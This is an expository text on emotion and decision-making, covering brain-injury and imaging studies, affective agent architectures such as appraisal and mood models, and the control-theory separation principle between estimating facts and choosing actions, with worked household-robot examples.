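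Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then performed about as well as healthy people. If they had lost a signal needed for choosing between uncertain options, they should have failed this version too, because the decks' averages and uncertainty were the same.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that reversing a preference itself requires a "stop" signal, which they identified as a somatic marker. They added that many of these patients do very well on a card-sorting test that also requires them to abandon an old rule. More generally, they argued that the hypothesis is that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know, so it never depended on players being ignorant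 of the game.

The argument about the stop signal is weak unless there is independent evidence that the signal is emotional. If anything that stops a habit counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis can accommodate almost any result. The card-sorting evidence is better because it suggests that the patients are not generally unable to change course. Both sides accept that some patients know which decks are good and choose the bad ones anyway. Maia and McClelland say that a break anywhere between knowledge and action could produce this pattern. So these cases show that knowing the better option is not always enough to make someone choose it, but they do not show that emotion normally connects knowledge to choice.

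### When emotion costs money

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, by Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), described a risky game in which people with damage to emotional areas of the brain did better than people without it. If emotion generally improved decisions, they should do worse in most such games. Players started with $20 and decided in each of 20 rounds whether to invest $1 on a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails, so investing was worth $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money. A player who invested every time had about a 13% chance of winning fewer than eight tosses and so finishing with less than $20.

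Shiv and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the ventromedial region, four to areas that sense the body, and three to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and with 7 patients who had damage to another part of the frontal lobes.

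| | Damage to emotional areas | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The share of rounds invested is a better measure than the final sum, which depends partly on luck. At these rates of investment, the expected final sums for the three groups would be about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00.

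All three groups invested often at the start, but the healthy players and the patients with other damage became more cautious as the game went on. Their reaction to losing cost them money. The coin was fair and they knew the odds, so a loss gave no information about the next toss. In the Iowa game, a loss does give information about the deck, and a player who reacts to it learns which decks to avoid. Sensitivity to losses can therefore help in one game and hurt in the other. Shiv and colleagues point to a similar difference, between decisions with known and unknown odds, but say they do not know whether it explains the results.

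The patients invested at nearly the same rate whatever had just happened, in a game that rewarded constant investment. If tails had returned only $1.50, investing would have been a bad bet and the same habit would have cost them money, so the result doesn't show that they were better investors. The experiment shows that emotion influences decisions about risk, for better or worse depending on the problem.

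### Emotional and cognitive regions

Imaging studies of healthy people have not divided the brain neatly into regions for emotion and regions for thought. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist et al., 2012) combined the results of many imaging studies to test whether each emotion has its own region, such as the amygdala for fear. Such a region would have to be active consistently during that emotion and not during others. The paper found little evidence of such regions. The same regions were active across several emotions and also contributed to mental operations that are not specifically emotional.

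That result concerns the boundaries between emotions. Luiz Pessoa examined the boundary between emotion and cognition in *On the relationship between emotion and cognition* (2008), a review he later drew on when writing about robots. He argued that the amygdala, which many textbooks call emotional, also affects attention and perception, and that the side of the prefrontal cortex, which they call cognitive, also responds to emotion. In one experiment, people watched a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral film clip and then did a memory task with words or faces. Activity in the side of the prefrontal cortex depended on the combination of clip and task, and could not be divided into a part due to each. Pessoa concluded that behaviour depends on changing networks of regions, none of which is purely emotional or purely cognitive.

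Overlap between regions does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. The smallest volume a typical scanner can distinguish contains many thousands of neurons, so two separate circuits could run through it. Emotions also differ in their overall patterns of activity. Wager and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, used the patterns reported in 148 studies to identify which of five emotions each study had examined. Their model was right 66% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The patterns spanned many regions, which is consistent with Lindquist's result.

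The best evidence for partly distinct circuits comes from brain injuries. In 1995, Bechara, Damasio and others repeatedly played a startling noise after certain sights or sounds. A patient without a working amygdala could say which sights or sounds came before the noise, but showed no skin conductance response to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed for new memories of facts, showed the opposite pattern. This comes close to Sternberg's test of separate modification, since each injury impaired one kind of learning and left the other intact. But the evidence comes from single patients and a very simple task. The split is harder to find in decisions, where people with damage to areas used for working memory also do badly on the Iowa game.

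### From injured brains to machines

People who decide badly after losing part of the brain had relied on that part throughout their development. Their poor decisions therefore do not show that every decision-maker needs an equivalent.

A simple program shows the problem with the inference. It takes ten cards from each deck in the Iowa game, records the average result, and then plays only the decks with the best averages. It breaks even on the first 40 cards and earns about $25 on each of the other 60, or $1,500 in total. The program has no body and no arousal. If an engineer deleted the averages but kept the log of every card, the program could still print a correct report on which decks are good, but it would have nothing to guide its next choice. It would then resemble the patients who understood the game and still lost, even though it never had emotions.

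The averages do part of what Damasio's markers do, because they rate each option by its past results. Damasio thinks people need such ratings because outcomes are uncertain, there are many of them, and time is short. All of these reasons can apply to machines. An agent choosing among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to consider. AlphaZero's network narrows a far larger set of options without any emotion, so a machine may need some way to narrow its options, but not necessarily an emotional one.

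The card-playing program does not prove that ratings like these are enough outside the laboratory. It chooses among four options that somebody else has defined, with results in dollars. The patients have the most trouble with work and friendship, where a person has to notice what the options are and decide what counts as a good result. A machine might need something closer to emotion for that, but the evidence from patients cannot settle the question because it comes only from humans.

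Copying human emotion too closely is also risky. In the investment game, a machine with a typical human reaction to losses would stop making a good bet after losing a coin toss, even though the loss carries no information about later tosses. But a machine that ignored its losses would never leave deck B in the Iowa game. An agent that plays both games needs a way to judge when a loss is informative.

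## Emotion as a control process in agent architectures

Designers of artificial agents have proposed several uses for emotion, and one of the oldest is deciding when to stop one task and start another. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how a mind that has many needs but can do only a few things at once could meet the urgent ones in time.

### Interrupting one task for another

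Simon argued that having several goals does not by itself require emotion, because an agent can put them in a queue. This works if the goals take up a small part of the agent's time and arise well before they become critical. It fails when a need has a deadline. For example, if a household robot with 30 minutes of charge starts a 40-minute clean and queues charging after it, the robot will run out of power before it finishes cleaning.

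An agent with deadlines needs an interrupt system. One process checks for urgent needs while the main task runs, either in parallel or by taking frequent short turns on the same processor. When it detects one, it sets aside the current task, which the agent may later resume or abandon. Simon described hunger and thirst as drives that grow with the hours of deprivation and interrupt the current task when they pass a threshold.

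Suppose the robot checks its battery every second and leaves for the charger when 6 minutes of charge remain. The trip takes 4 minutes if the door is open but 9 if it is shut, so the robot would run out on the way whenever the door is shut. A better rule compares the remaining charge with the length of the route the robot believes it must take. The interrupt then still serves the goal of keeping the battery charged, but its timing depends on the robot's belief about the door.

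Simon identified the interrupt mechanism with emotion. In people, a sudden noise, a bodily need or an anxious memory can trigger the mechanism. The body then becomes aroused, and he assumed that this arousal produces feelings. His theory explains why emotion often fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one has combined talking and balancing into a single task and rarely needs to interrupt either. The theory also explains how emotion can do harm, since a stimulus that keeps interrupting a person's response to it prevents any organised response. He thought the theory probably did not cover the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music.

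Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), working in the same tradition, proposed that emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals, and that different emotions go with different courses of action.

Interruption is probably one of the things emotion does in people, and one that an unemotional priority rule can do in a machine. The robot's battery rule does everything an interrupt system has to do, yet it only compares two numbers. If interruption were enough for emotion, a phone that pauses a game for an incoming call would have emotions.

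### Deciding what to consider

Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotion also limits what a person takes into account. Almost any fact might bear on a decision, and checking them all would take too long. Someone who smells smoke thinks about the exits and the children and ignores the unpaid bill on the table, without first considering whether the bill matters. This kind of filter determines what an agent considers after an interrupt has switched it to a new problem.

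A priority rule can do part of this job too. An engineer might program the robot to consider only routes to the charger when its battery is low, which would stop it from thinking about the carpet. But the robot would also ignore a person holding out a spare battery, unless the engineer had thought of that. De Sousa's argument is most convincing in situations like this, where fixed rules fail because their designers did not foresee what would happen.

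A learned filter such as AlphaZero's network can deal with new situations without being emotional. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, accepts that large searches need such shortcuts and points out that they can work without generating emotion. A household robot's filter would have a harder task, because AlphaZero has one goal, whereas what is relevant to the robot depends on which of its needs is most pressing. The robot's filter would have to take those needs into account, and in that respect it would resemble emotion.

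### Disagreement about where emotion belongs

Sloman thinks that many emotions arise from the interaction of mechanisms that exist for other reasons. He proposes that the human mind has three layers, all running at once. The reactive layer responds directly to what the senses detect. The deliberative layer works out what would happen if the agent took different actions. The *meta-management* layer monitors the agent's own thinking and partly controls it, as when a woman notices that she is repeating a worry and makes herself stop.

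Deliberation is slow and can handle only a little at a time, so the design includes two ways of managing interruptions. An attention filter keeps out minor interruptions, and its threshold can rise when the current task is urgent and intricate. A fast alarm system reacts to simple patterns and can redirect the whole agent, though it makes mistakes. A robot carrying a hot drink down a step should ignore dust on the carpet but react immediately if it starts to tip over.

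Each layer makes different emotions possible. Being startled requires only the reactive layer and its alarm. Apprehension about a risky plan requires deliberation, because the agent has to imagine the plan failing. Grief, infatuation and humiliation require meta-management, because they involve partly losing control over attention, and an agent without meta-management never has that control. On this account, grief could arise in any robot that directs its own thoughts and sometimes fails to, without engineers building it in.

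Sloman uses this account to reject Damasio's argument that intelligence requires emotion. The brain injuries of the patients Damasio describes may have damaged a mechanism for controlling attention, which people need both to manage their lives and to have certain emotions. Sloman compares these emotions to *thrashing*, which happens when a computer runs so many programs that it spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that limited the computer to one program at a time would end both the thrashing and the benefits of running several programs, but this would not show that thrashing is useful.

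The analogy fits infatuation better than being startled, because being startled often helps. Sloman accepts that alarms are useful and that some emotions have important biological roles, but he thinks alarms make up for slow deliberation and incomplete information. If so, a machine that reasons faster would need them less, unless events around it also happen faster.

In the IBM research report *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) argue that emotion needs its own mechanism. This mechanism would coordinate the architecture's layers, help the agent respond to new situations, give meaning to its experience, and let it acquire goals and act on them. Without it, they argue, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cite experiments in which changing people's emotional state affected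 their memory, perception and attention.

Like the studies of brain injury, these experiments concern only people. The argument about conflicts is more relevant to machines. Ten needs can conflict in 45 pairs, and designers would rather not write a rule for each pair. But with a common scale of urgency, they would need only ten rules, each calculating the urgency of one need, and the agent could attend to the most urgent. Alvarado and colleagues would reply that calling a coordinating process something other than emotional does not change its function. In that case, part of their disagreement with Sloman is about the word "emotional", and the rest is an engineering question about whether one mechanism should coordinate the whole agent.

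Luiz Pessoa, who reviewed the overlap between emotion and cognition in the brain, thinks emotion should not be added to robots as a separate mechanism. Bownds (2017), in *Do intelligent robots need emotion?*, quotes extracts from an essay in which Pessoa argues that emotion and every other component of a robot's architecture should influence each other, making the design "strongly non-modular". He also considers it too simple to describe emotion as a bias that boosts some perceptions or plans. In his view, the significance of things to the robot should be part of all its computations.

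Pessoa's evidence also comes from brains, and in a robot, a modular design can also give emotion widespread influence. One small program could calculate urgency and send the result to the camera, the planner and the motors, and engineers could replace that program without rebuilding the rest. If every part also influenced emotion in its own way, as Pessoa recommends, it would be much harder to replace the program or find the cause of a mistake. A builder would want evidence of better performance before accepting these difficulties.

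Some designs are harder to classify. *Emotional metacontrol of attention*, about a robot that searches for objects by sight, draws on earlier work that described an agent as two coupled controllers, one for its physical surroundings and the other for its social ones. Emotions result from how the two controllers interact. The controllers are a way of grouping related processes and need not be separate structures in the robot.

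### Calculating fear from a belief and a goal

Appraisal models specify how an emotion depends on what an agent knows and what it is trying to achieve. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe a model of this kind. It appraises the agent's interpretation of its situation, including its beliefs, desires and intentions, along several variables. Suppose the household robot finds the hall door shut when its battery is low:

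| Variable | Question | Robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the event matter to a goal? | Yes, to reaching the charger |
| Desirability | How good or bad is the outcome? | Running out of charge would cost 10 |
| Likelihood | How likely is the outcome? | 40% |
| Unexpectedness | Was the event predictable? | No, the door is usually open |
| Attribution | Who caused it, and are they to blame? | Somebody shut the door, perhaps by accident |
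| Controllability | Can the agent do anything about it? | Yes, it can try the detour |

The combination of answers determines the emotion. An uncertain bad outcome produces fear, while a certain one produces distress. If someone else is to blame, the result may be anger.

A simple rule for the intensity of fear multiplies the likelihood of a loss by its size. If the robot has a 40% chance of running out, and running out would mean a loss of 10, its fear is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it learns that the detour is clear and the chance is only 10%, its fear falls to 1. If the chance stays at 40% but its owner gives it a less important task, so that the loss would be only 2, its fear falls to 0.8. Fear therefore depends on both a belief and a goal. An 80% chance of losing 5 would also produce a fear of 4, so an observer who knew only the robot's level of fear could not work out what it believed or what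 it was trying to avoid.

A designer can still keep knowledge and goals apart despite this dependence. In the example, each changed while the other stayed the same, and the fear changed both times. But knowledge and goals stop being separable in operation if fear can in turn change beliefs. Appraisal leads to *coping*, in which the agent may act on the problem or abandon the goal. People also cope by persuading themselves that a danger is small. If a robot copied this habit, raising the penalty for running out of charge could make it believe that running out was less likely, without any new evidence.

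An appraisal model also has to explain why some emotions are immediate and others follow reflection. Theorists often propose two kinds of appraisal, a fast one that responds to patterns and a slow one that deliberates. Marsella and Gratch think this confuses appraisal with inference. In EMA, there is a single automatic appraisal process, and some emotions come later because the cognition that works out the situation takes time. The robot would appraise the shut door as soon as it saw it. If its planner discovered a minute later that the detour was blocked too, the same process would produce a stronger fear.

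### Moods that carry over from recent events

An appraisal concerns a particular event, but a mood can affect decisions about something else. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, represents a robot's mood by two numbers between 0 and 1, positive affect *P* and negative affect *N*. A success raises *P* and a failure raises *N*, in each case by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Both numbers gradually fade. When the robot considers asking someone for directions, it calculates the value of asking as

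*u* = (1 + *P*² − *N*²) × *p* × *b* − *c*,

where *p* is its estimated chance of success, *b* the benefit of success and *c* the cost of trying.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *b* is 10 and *c* is 2. In a neutral mood, *P* and *N* are both 0, so asking is worth 3 and the robot asks. The room is noisy, and every attempt fails. If each failure moves *N* halfway to 1, it rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. If we ignore the fading, the value of asking drops below zero after the third failure and the robot gives up. If each failure moves *N* only a fifth of the way to 1, the robot gives up after the seventh. Scheutz suggests that the robot could learn a suitable fraction for each kind of action.

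A robot that counted failed requests could do much the same. If it started as though it had seen one success and one failure, its estimated chance of success would be 1 in 2. After four more failures, the estimate would be 1 in 6 and asking would be worth about −0.33, so it would stop. The count has the advantage of responding only to failed requests, while mood responds to failures of every kind. If collisions with chairs lowered the robot's mood as much as failed requests did, four collisions would make the more persistent robot give up after three failed requests instead of seven. Scheutz acknowledges this problem and regards mood as a substitute for better records when the robot lacks them.

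Eran Eldar and colleagues argue in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) that letting one outcome affect expectations about others can be useful. They propose that mood reflects recent differences between the rewards a person received and those they expected. Mood then changes how good the next reward seems, and so what the person learns from it.

Suppose a fruit picker in spring expects 5 apples from each tree, but the first two trees each yield 7, a surprise of +2. If mood moves halfway towards each new surprise, it rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The third tree also yields 7. A learner without moods who moves halfway towards each new result would now expect 6 apples from that tree next time. If the good mood makes 7 apples seem like 8.5, the learner expects 6.75. This higher estimate predicts the next visit better if the whole orchard is ripening, but worse if the first two trees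 were just lucky. Eldar and colleagues suggest that faults in this mechanism might contribute to mood disorders.

Mood helps when outcomes have a common cause. A worn-out sensor might make a robot both misunderstand speech and bump into chairs, so general pessimism would be reasonable. If the causes were unrelated, separate counts for each kind of outcome would be better. An engineer could also program the robot to learn which outcomes tend to change together. This would provide the benefit of mood without its mistakes, but would require more memory and computation.

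Other learning agents derive emotion-like signals from quantities they already calculate. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland et al., 2018) reviews such designs. A designer might call a sudden rise in expected reward "joy" and a sudden fall "distress". In the kitchen, the household robot expects a total future reward of −4. After a minute, for which it receives a reward of −1, it sees that the door is shut and now expects −9. The surprise is the reward received plus the new expectation minus the old one, or −1 − 9 + 4 = −6. This signal might alter the robot's rewards, how fast it learns or which action it chooses. In some systems, it only controls the robot's facial expression, so removing it would not change the robot's decisions.

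### Comparing agents with and without affect

To find out whether affect helps an agent, researchers have to compare an agent that has it with a good alternative that doesn't. Scheutz proposes to measure an agent's performance relative to the resources it uses. A chess program that searches exhaustively might win more games than one that relies on quick affective evaluations, but fewer per unit of computation.

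Scheutz and his colleagues ran simulations in which agents foraged on an open plane, competed for food and reproduced. They typically measured success by the number of survivors after many generations. Under many conditions, the agents evolved states that worked like hunger and thirst, pulling them more strongly towards food or water as their reserves fell. They also tended to evolve fear-like states, but not anger-like ones. Very simple planning abilities gave no advantage, especially once the researchers accounted for the resources that processing used. In conflicts over food, groups did significantly better when agents displayed their fear honestly and responded to the fear of others.

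But an unemotional rule did best in another comparison. Some agents kept a tally of the conflicts they had won and lost, and used it to decide who should get the food. More of them survived than agents with mood-like dispositions, such as general anxiety or a tendency to seek conflict. At every setting compared, they also did better than agents that avoided their own kind and were aggressive towards others. However, the tally gave them a memory of past conflicts, which a fixed disposition does not, so the result may show the value of memory more than any disadvantage of emotion.

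These experiments suggest that simple affect-like control can be worth its cost, but that a well-chosen rule can outperform it. Scheutz reports which designs did better but not by how much, and most of the experiments used a single overall cost instead of a separate cost for each mechanism. The agents were also very simple. He found surprisingly little work on how affect interacts with planning and reasoning, which claims about intelligent robots would need as support.

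### When a variable deserves an emotional name

In the foraging experiments, "hunger-like" described what a state did, but designers have often used such labels less carefully. Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, criticises researchers who say a robot has emotions without explaining why its internal states count as emotions. He wants them to specify what kind of state they mean, how it differs from other states with the same label, how they built it, and why the result is a state of that kind.

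One of Sloman's examples is a program with a state called "disappointment" that leads to another called "sadness". The program copies a sequence that occurs in people, but it may leave out everything that causes the sequence in them. Sloman applies the same standard to his own program, in which simulated robots can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and describes it as only an elementary teaching tool.

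Scheutz also distinguishes having an emotion from having a feeling and from being aware of either. He thinks an agent could have an emotion if its architecture supported the right processes, such as appraisal. To have feelings, it would also need to represent and monitor parts of itself, and awareness would require more, including some form of attention. The robot's fear value of 4 at the shut door meets at most the requirement for an emotion. It depends on a threat, as human fear does, but renaming it "expected loss" would not change the robot's behavior.

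## When working out the facts can be split from choosing an action

The household robot's fear of running out of charge combines a belief with a goal, but a designer can still separate the two. Since about 1960, control theorists, who study how to steer systems such as aircraft, have worked out when an agent can separate facts from goals and still act as well as possible.

Their main result, the *separation principle*, states that under certain conditions an optimal agent can consist of an *estimator*, which works out the state of the world from observations, and a *controller*, which uses only that estimate to choose actions. The agent is then separable in design, meaning that one team could build the estimator without knowing the agent's goal, and another could build the controller without knowing what sensors the agent has. The result depends heavily on those conditions.

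### Estimating a position and steering towards it

The classic case is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem. The state *x* changes in a linear way, the sensor reading *y* depends on it linearly, and random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution affects both:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + noise

*y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + noise

Here *u* is the agent's command, and *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices. The cost is quadratic, which means that it adds up squared errors and squared effort. The best command is then

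*u*ₜ = *K*ₜ*x̂*ₜ

where *x̂*ₜ is the estimate from a procedure called the Kalman filter and *K*ₜ is a gain matrix. The gain depends on the costs and on how commands move the system, but not on the sensors. The filter depends on the sensors and the noise, but not on the costs.

Suppose the robot predicts from its earlier movements that it is 20 cm from its charger, with a variance (average squared error) of 4. A sensor with a variance of 12 reads 30 cm. The filter gives the new reading a weight of 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, so the estimate becomes 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 22.5 cm. The robot has one move left and must minimize four times the square of the remaining distance plus the square of the distance it drives. The best move is to drive 0.8 times the estimate, or 18 cm.

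The way the robot estimates the distance and the fraction of that distance it should drive can each change without any adjustment to the other. If the penalty for driving becomes four times as large, the robot should drive only half the estimated distance rather than 0.8 of it, but the estimate is still 22.5 cm. If engineers instead fit a better sensor with a variance of 4, the estimate becomes 25 cm, but the robot should still drive 0.8 of it.

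The controller's best move does not depend on how uncertain the estimate is. The expected squared distance left after a move is the squared distance from the best guess plus the variance, and no move can change the variance. It is therefore optimal here to act as if the best guess were true, a property engineers call *certainty equivalence*.

This split depends on the robot's movements leaving its uncertainty unchanged. When it drives 18 cm, the filter subtracts 18 cm from the estimate, so the error stays the same. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early work often assumed this without proof. In continuous time, one has to rule out that a nonlinear controller extracts extra information from the data. The usual step-by-step version avoids this difficulty. According to *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial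 information* (2019), the principle rests on the linear system and quadratic cost. The starting state need not be Gaussian, although the filter is simpler when it is.

### Planning with a belief state

A best guess is not enough in most other problems. If the charger is in one of two rooms, the average of the two locations might be inside a wall, so the agent has to keep its whole belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces this approach to Åström in 1965 and to Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998.

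After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The formula contains no reward term. Its sum gives the probability of each new state *s*′ after the action. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the observation in that state, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

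The reward appears in the planner, which treats the belief state as if it were the state of the world and chooses the action with the highest value:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ]

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the value of the beliefs it may lead to. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the resulting agent as two functions. The first maps the agent's information to a belief state, and the second maps that belief state to an action.

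Suppose the robot thinks the charger is in the left room with probability 0.7 and in the right room with probability 0.3. Choosing correctly earns 10 and choosing wrongly costs 5. Going left at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The robot could instead look first, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time:

| Sensor reading | Probability of the reading | Updated chance of left | Best choice | Expected earnings |
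|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0.90 | Go left | 8.55 |
| Right | 0.38 | 0.37 | Go right | 4.47 |

Looking first has an expected value of 0.62 × 8.55 + 0.38 × 4.47 = 7.0, where 0.62 and 0.38 are the probabilities of the two readings. That is 1.5 more than going left at once. Looking helps only because a reading of "right" changes what the robot does. If the robot had started out 90% sure of the left room, it would go left whatever the sensor showed, so looking would add no value.

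If the stakes are ten times smaller, a correct choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5. If looking also subtracts 0.5, going left at once is worth 0.55, while looking first is worth 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so the robot no longer looks. At full stakes, it would still look despite the same deduction, because 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5 is more than 5.5.

Both robots update their beliefs by the same rule, but the robot with high stakes ends up 90% or 37% sure that the charger is on the left, while the robot with low stakes stays at 70%, because the goal has changed what the robot learns. An experimenter who compared only their final beliefs might conclude that the robots' goals were distorting their judgement. The experimenter could test this by showing both robots the same evidence. If they then reached the same belief, their goals would be affecting only which evidence they collected. A robot that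 coped with danger by underestimating it would fail this test.

### When every movement changes what the agent can see

In the charger problem, looking and moving are different actions. Often a single action does both, as when a robot driving round a table also gets a better view. Its controller then has to account for how each movement will affect later estimates.

In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem by letting the command *u* affect how strongly the sensor responds to the state *x*. In the simplest case, the sensor reading is (*C*₀ + *C*₁*u*) × *x* plus noise. If the standard controller chooses the command that makes *C*₀ + *C*₁*u* zero, the reading is pure noise. Sattar and colleagues prove for a two-step problem that, if the sensor is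 accurate enough, this command is a local maximum of the cost. A slightly larger or smaller command would do better because the reading would then contain information about the state.

The failure can also last indefinitely. Suppose *C*₀ is zero and the robot's estimate puts it exactly on target. The standard controller issues no command, so the sensor returns only noise and the estimate never changes. If the robot is actually far from its target, it will stay there.

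The Kalman filter still calculates the right probabilities in this problem, but certainty equivalence fails because the controller can no longer ignore how uncertain the estimate is. A planner that works with the whole belief state, as in the charger calculation, would account for the value of seeing. The broader form of the separation principle therefore still holds, although finding the best plan becomes much harder.

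### Witsenhausen's counterexample

A problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968 is a more serious challenge to splitting working out the facts from choosing an action. It has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, but its two controllers have different information.

Two robots move a trolley along a track towards a zero mark. The trolley's starting position is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Robot A moves first and knows the position exactly, but it incurs a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance it moves the trolley. Robot B then moves the trolley without penalty, but its sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The robots share a further penalty equal to the square of the trolley's final distance from the mark.

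If A does nothing, B's estimation errors lead to an average penalty of 25/26, or about 0.96. If A moves the trolley all the way to the mark, the average penalty is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No linear rule, in which each robot moves the trolley by a fixed proportion of what it observes, brings the average penalty below about 0.96.

A nonlinear rule does far better. A pushes the trolley to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, at an average cost of about 0.40. If B's sensor then reads 4.3, B can be almost certain that the trolley is at 5 and moves it back by 5. The total cost therefore stays at about 0.40. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes this kind of two-point strategy, which Witsenhausen used to show that nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones.

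The two robots' rules have to be designed together because A's push also works as a message to B. B can read 4.3 as 5 only if it knows at which positions A leaves the trolley, and A's best push depends on how B interprets the reading. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that this difficulty remains even when the controllers have a separate communication channel.

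Linear rules are still best in some versions of the problem. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly which ones. If the trolley's starting position has a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, a linear rule is best whatever the penalty on A's movements. At a standard deviation of 5, their formula implies that the penalty would have to rise from 0.04 to about 3.9 before a linear rule became best. Below that threshold, Lu and Li find that the best rule is too irregular for any formula from a very broad class to express exactly.

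The counterexample applies to an agent that forgets or whose parts do not share information, but not to a single agent that remembers everything, because its later self knows all that its earlier self knew. For example, a robot that lost its memory at every recharge might do well to park facing the room that still needed cleaning, but it could use this clue after recharging only if it still knew the habit.

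### Limited memory and irrelevant facts

The separation principle also assumes that the agent can calculate its belief state. A flat described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ possible states, and a full belief state assigns a probability to each. A real robot has to approximate it, and the best approximation depends on what the robot is for.

A robot that can store only one fact might do best to remember which room the charger is in, because this raises its expected earnings from 5.5 to 10. If its owner starts charging it by hand, that fact becomes worthless, and the robot should remember which floor is dirty instead. An engineer who changed the robot's goal would therefore also have to change its estimator.

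A complete belief state can be wasteful even when memory is plentiful. Under the theorem, the robot tracks the position of every book in the flat, though no book affects how it cleans or charges. A builder who knows that the goal will never change can leave the books out. This is risky for an agent whose tasks may change, because facts that look useless now may matter later, as much of what people know about rocks did once somebody wanted to smelt metal.

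### Learning about the world before knowing the goal

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for any goal. In their set-up, the agent first explores an environment without a reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from the data it has already collected.

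The agent first learns how to reach each state. For each one, the algorithm sets a temporary reward, given only for arriving at that state, and uses an existing learning method to maximize it. The agent then follows a random mixture of the resulting policies and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and it can plan for any reward using those estimates. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward under any policy.

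With high probability, this produces policies within a chosen error ε of the best for any number of reward functions, even deliberately difficult ones. For *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the *S*² factor. When the reward is known in advance, the number of episodes needed grows only linearly with *S*.

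Leaving the goal open therefore multiplies the exploration needed by about the number of states, *S*. For a flat with 100 states, that could mean about 100 times as many episodes. The agent needs more data because it must estimate the probability of every possible next state, whereas a known goal requires only the average value of what follows each action. Less exploration is needed if the goals will come from a list of *N* possibilities. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an algorithm for that case whose exploration requirement grows with *S* and the logarithm of *N*.

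This result strongly supports separating knowledge from goals in design, because it limits how much is lost by doing so. It covers environments with a manageable number of states that the agent can observe directly, so it doesn't apply to the robot that cannot see where its charger is. The exploring agent also has goals of a kind, since it pursues one temporary reward after another, but these don't depend on the goal its user will eventually choose.

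### Deriving belief and desire

According to a recent argument, the separation principle explains why people describe agents in terms of beliefs and desires. The argument starts with the problem of finding the rule for choosing the next action, given past observations and actions, that earns the most reward. This problem can be stated without referring to beliefs or desires. By the separation principle, the best rule can always be written as an estimator followed by a controller. The estimator's output behaves like belief, and the controller, the only part that depends on the reward, behaves like desire. On this view, the distinction between belief and desire follows from the mathematics of acting well, so philosophers do not have to assume it on the basis of everyday psychology.

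The argument has two limits. The derivation assumes a reward from the start, so it explains why an agent's desires can be kept separate from its beliefs, but not why the agent has desires. The principle also describes only one way to build an optimal agent. A system trained end to end might produce the same actions in another way, such as by using an enormous table that lists what to do after every possible history.

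Even an agent close to optimal may not contain the information in the belief state in any form, because the belief state is *sufficient* for acting optimally but not always necessary. At full stakes, a robot with the fixed rule "look, then go wherever the sensor points" earns the optimal 7.0 without storing 0.7, 0.90 or any other probability. It would need the probabilities if its stakes or sensors varied. Evidence of belief states should therefore be easier to find in systems that handle many tasks. Theorems showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's policy also rely on the agent being competent at many goals.

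### Belief states inside trained networks

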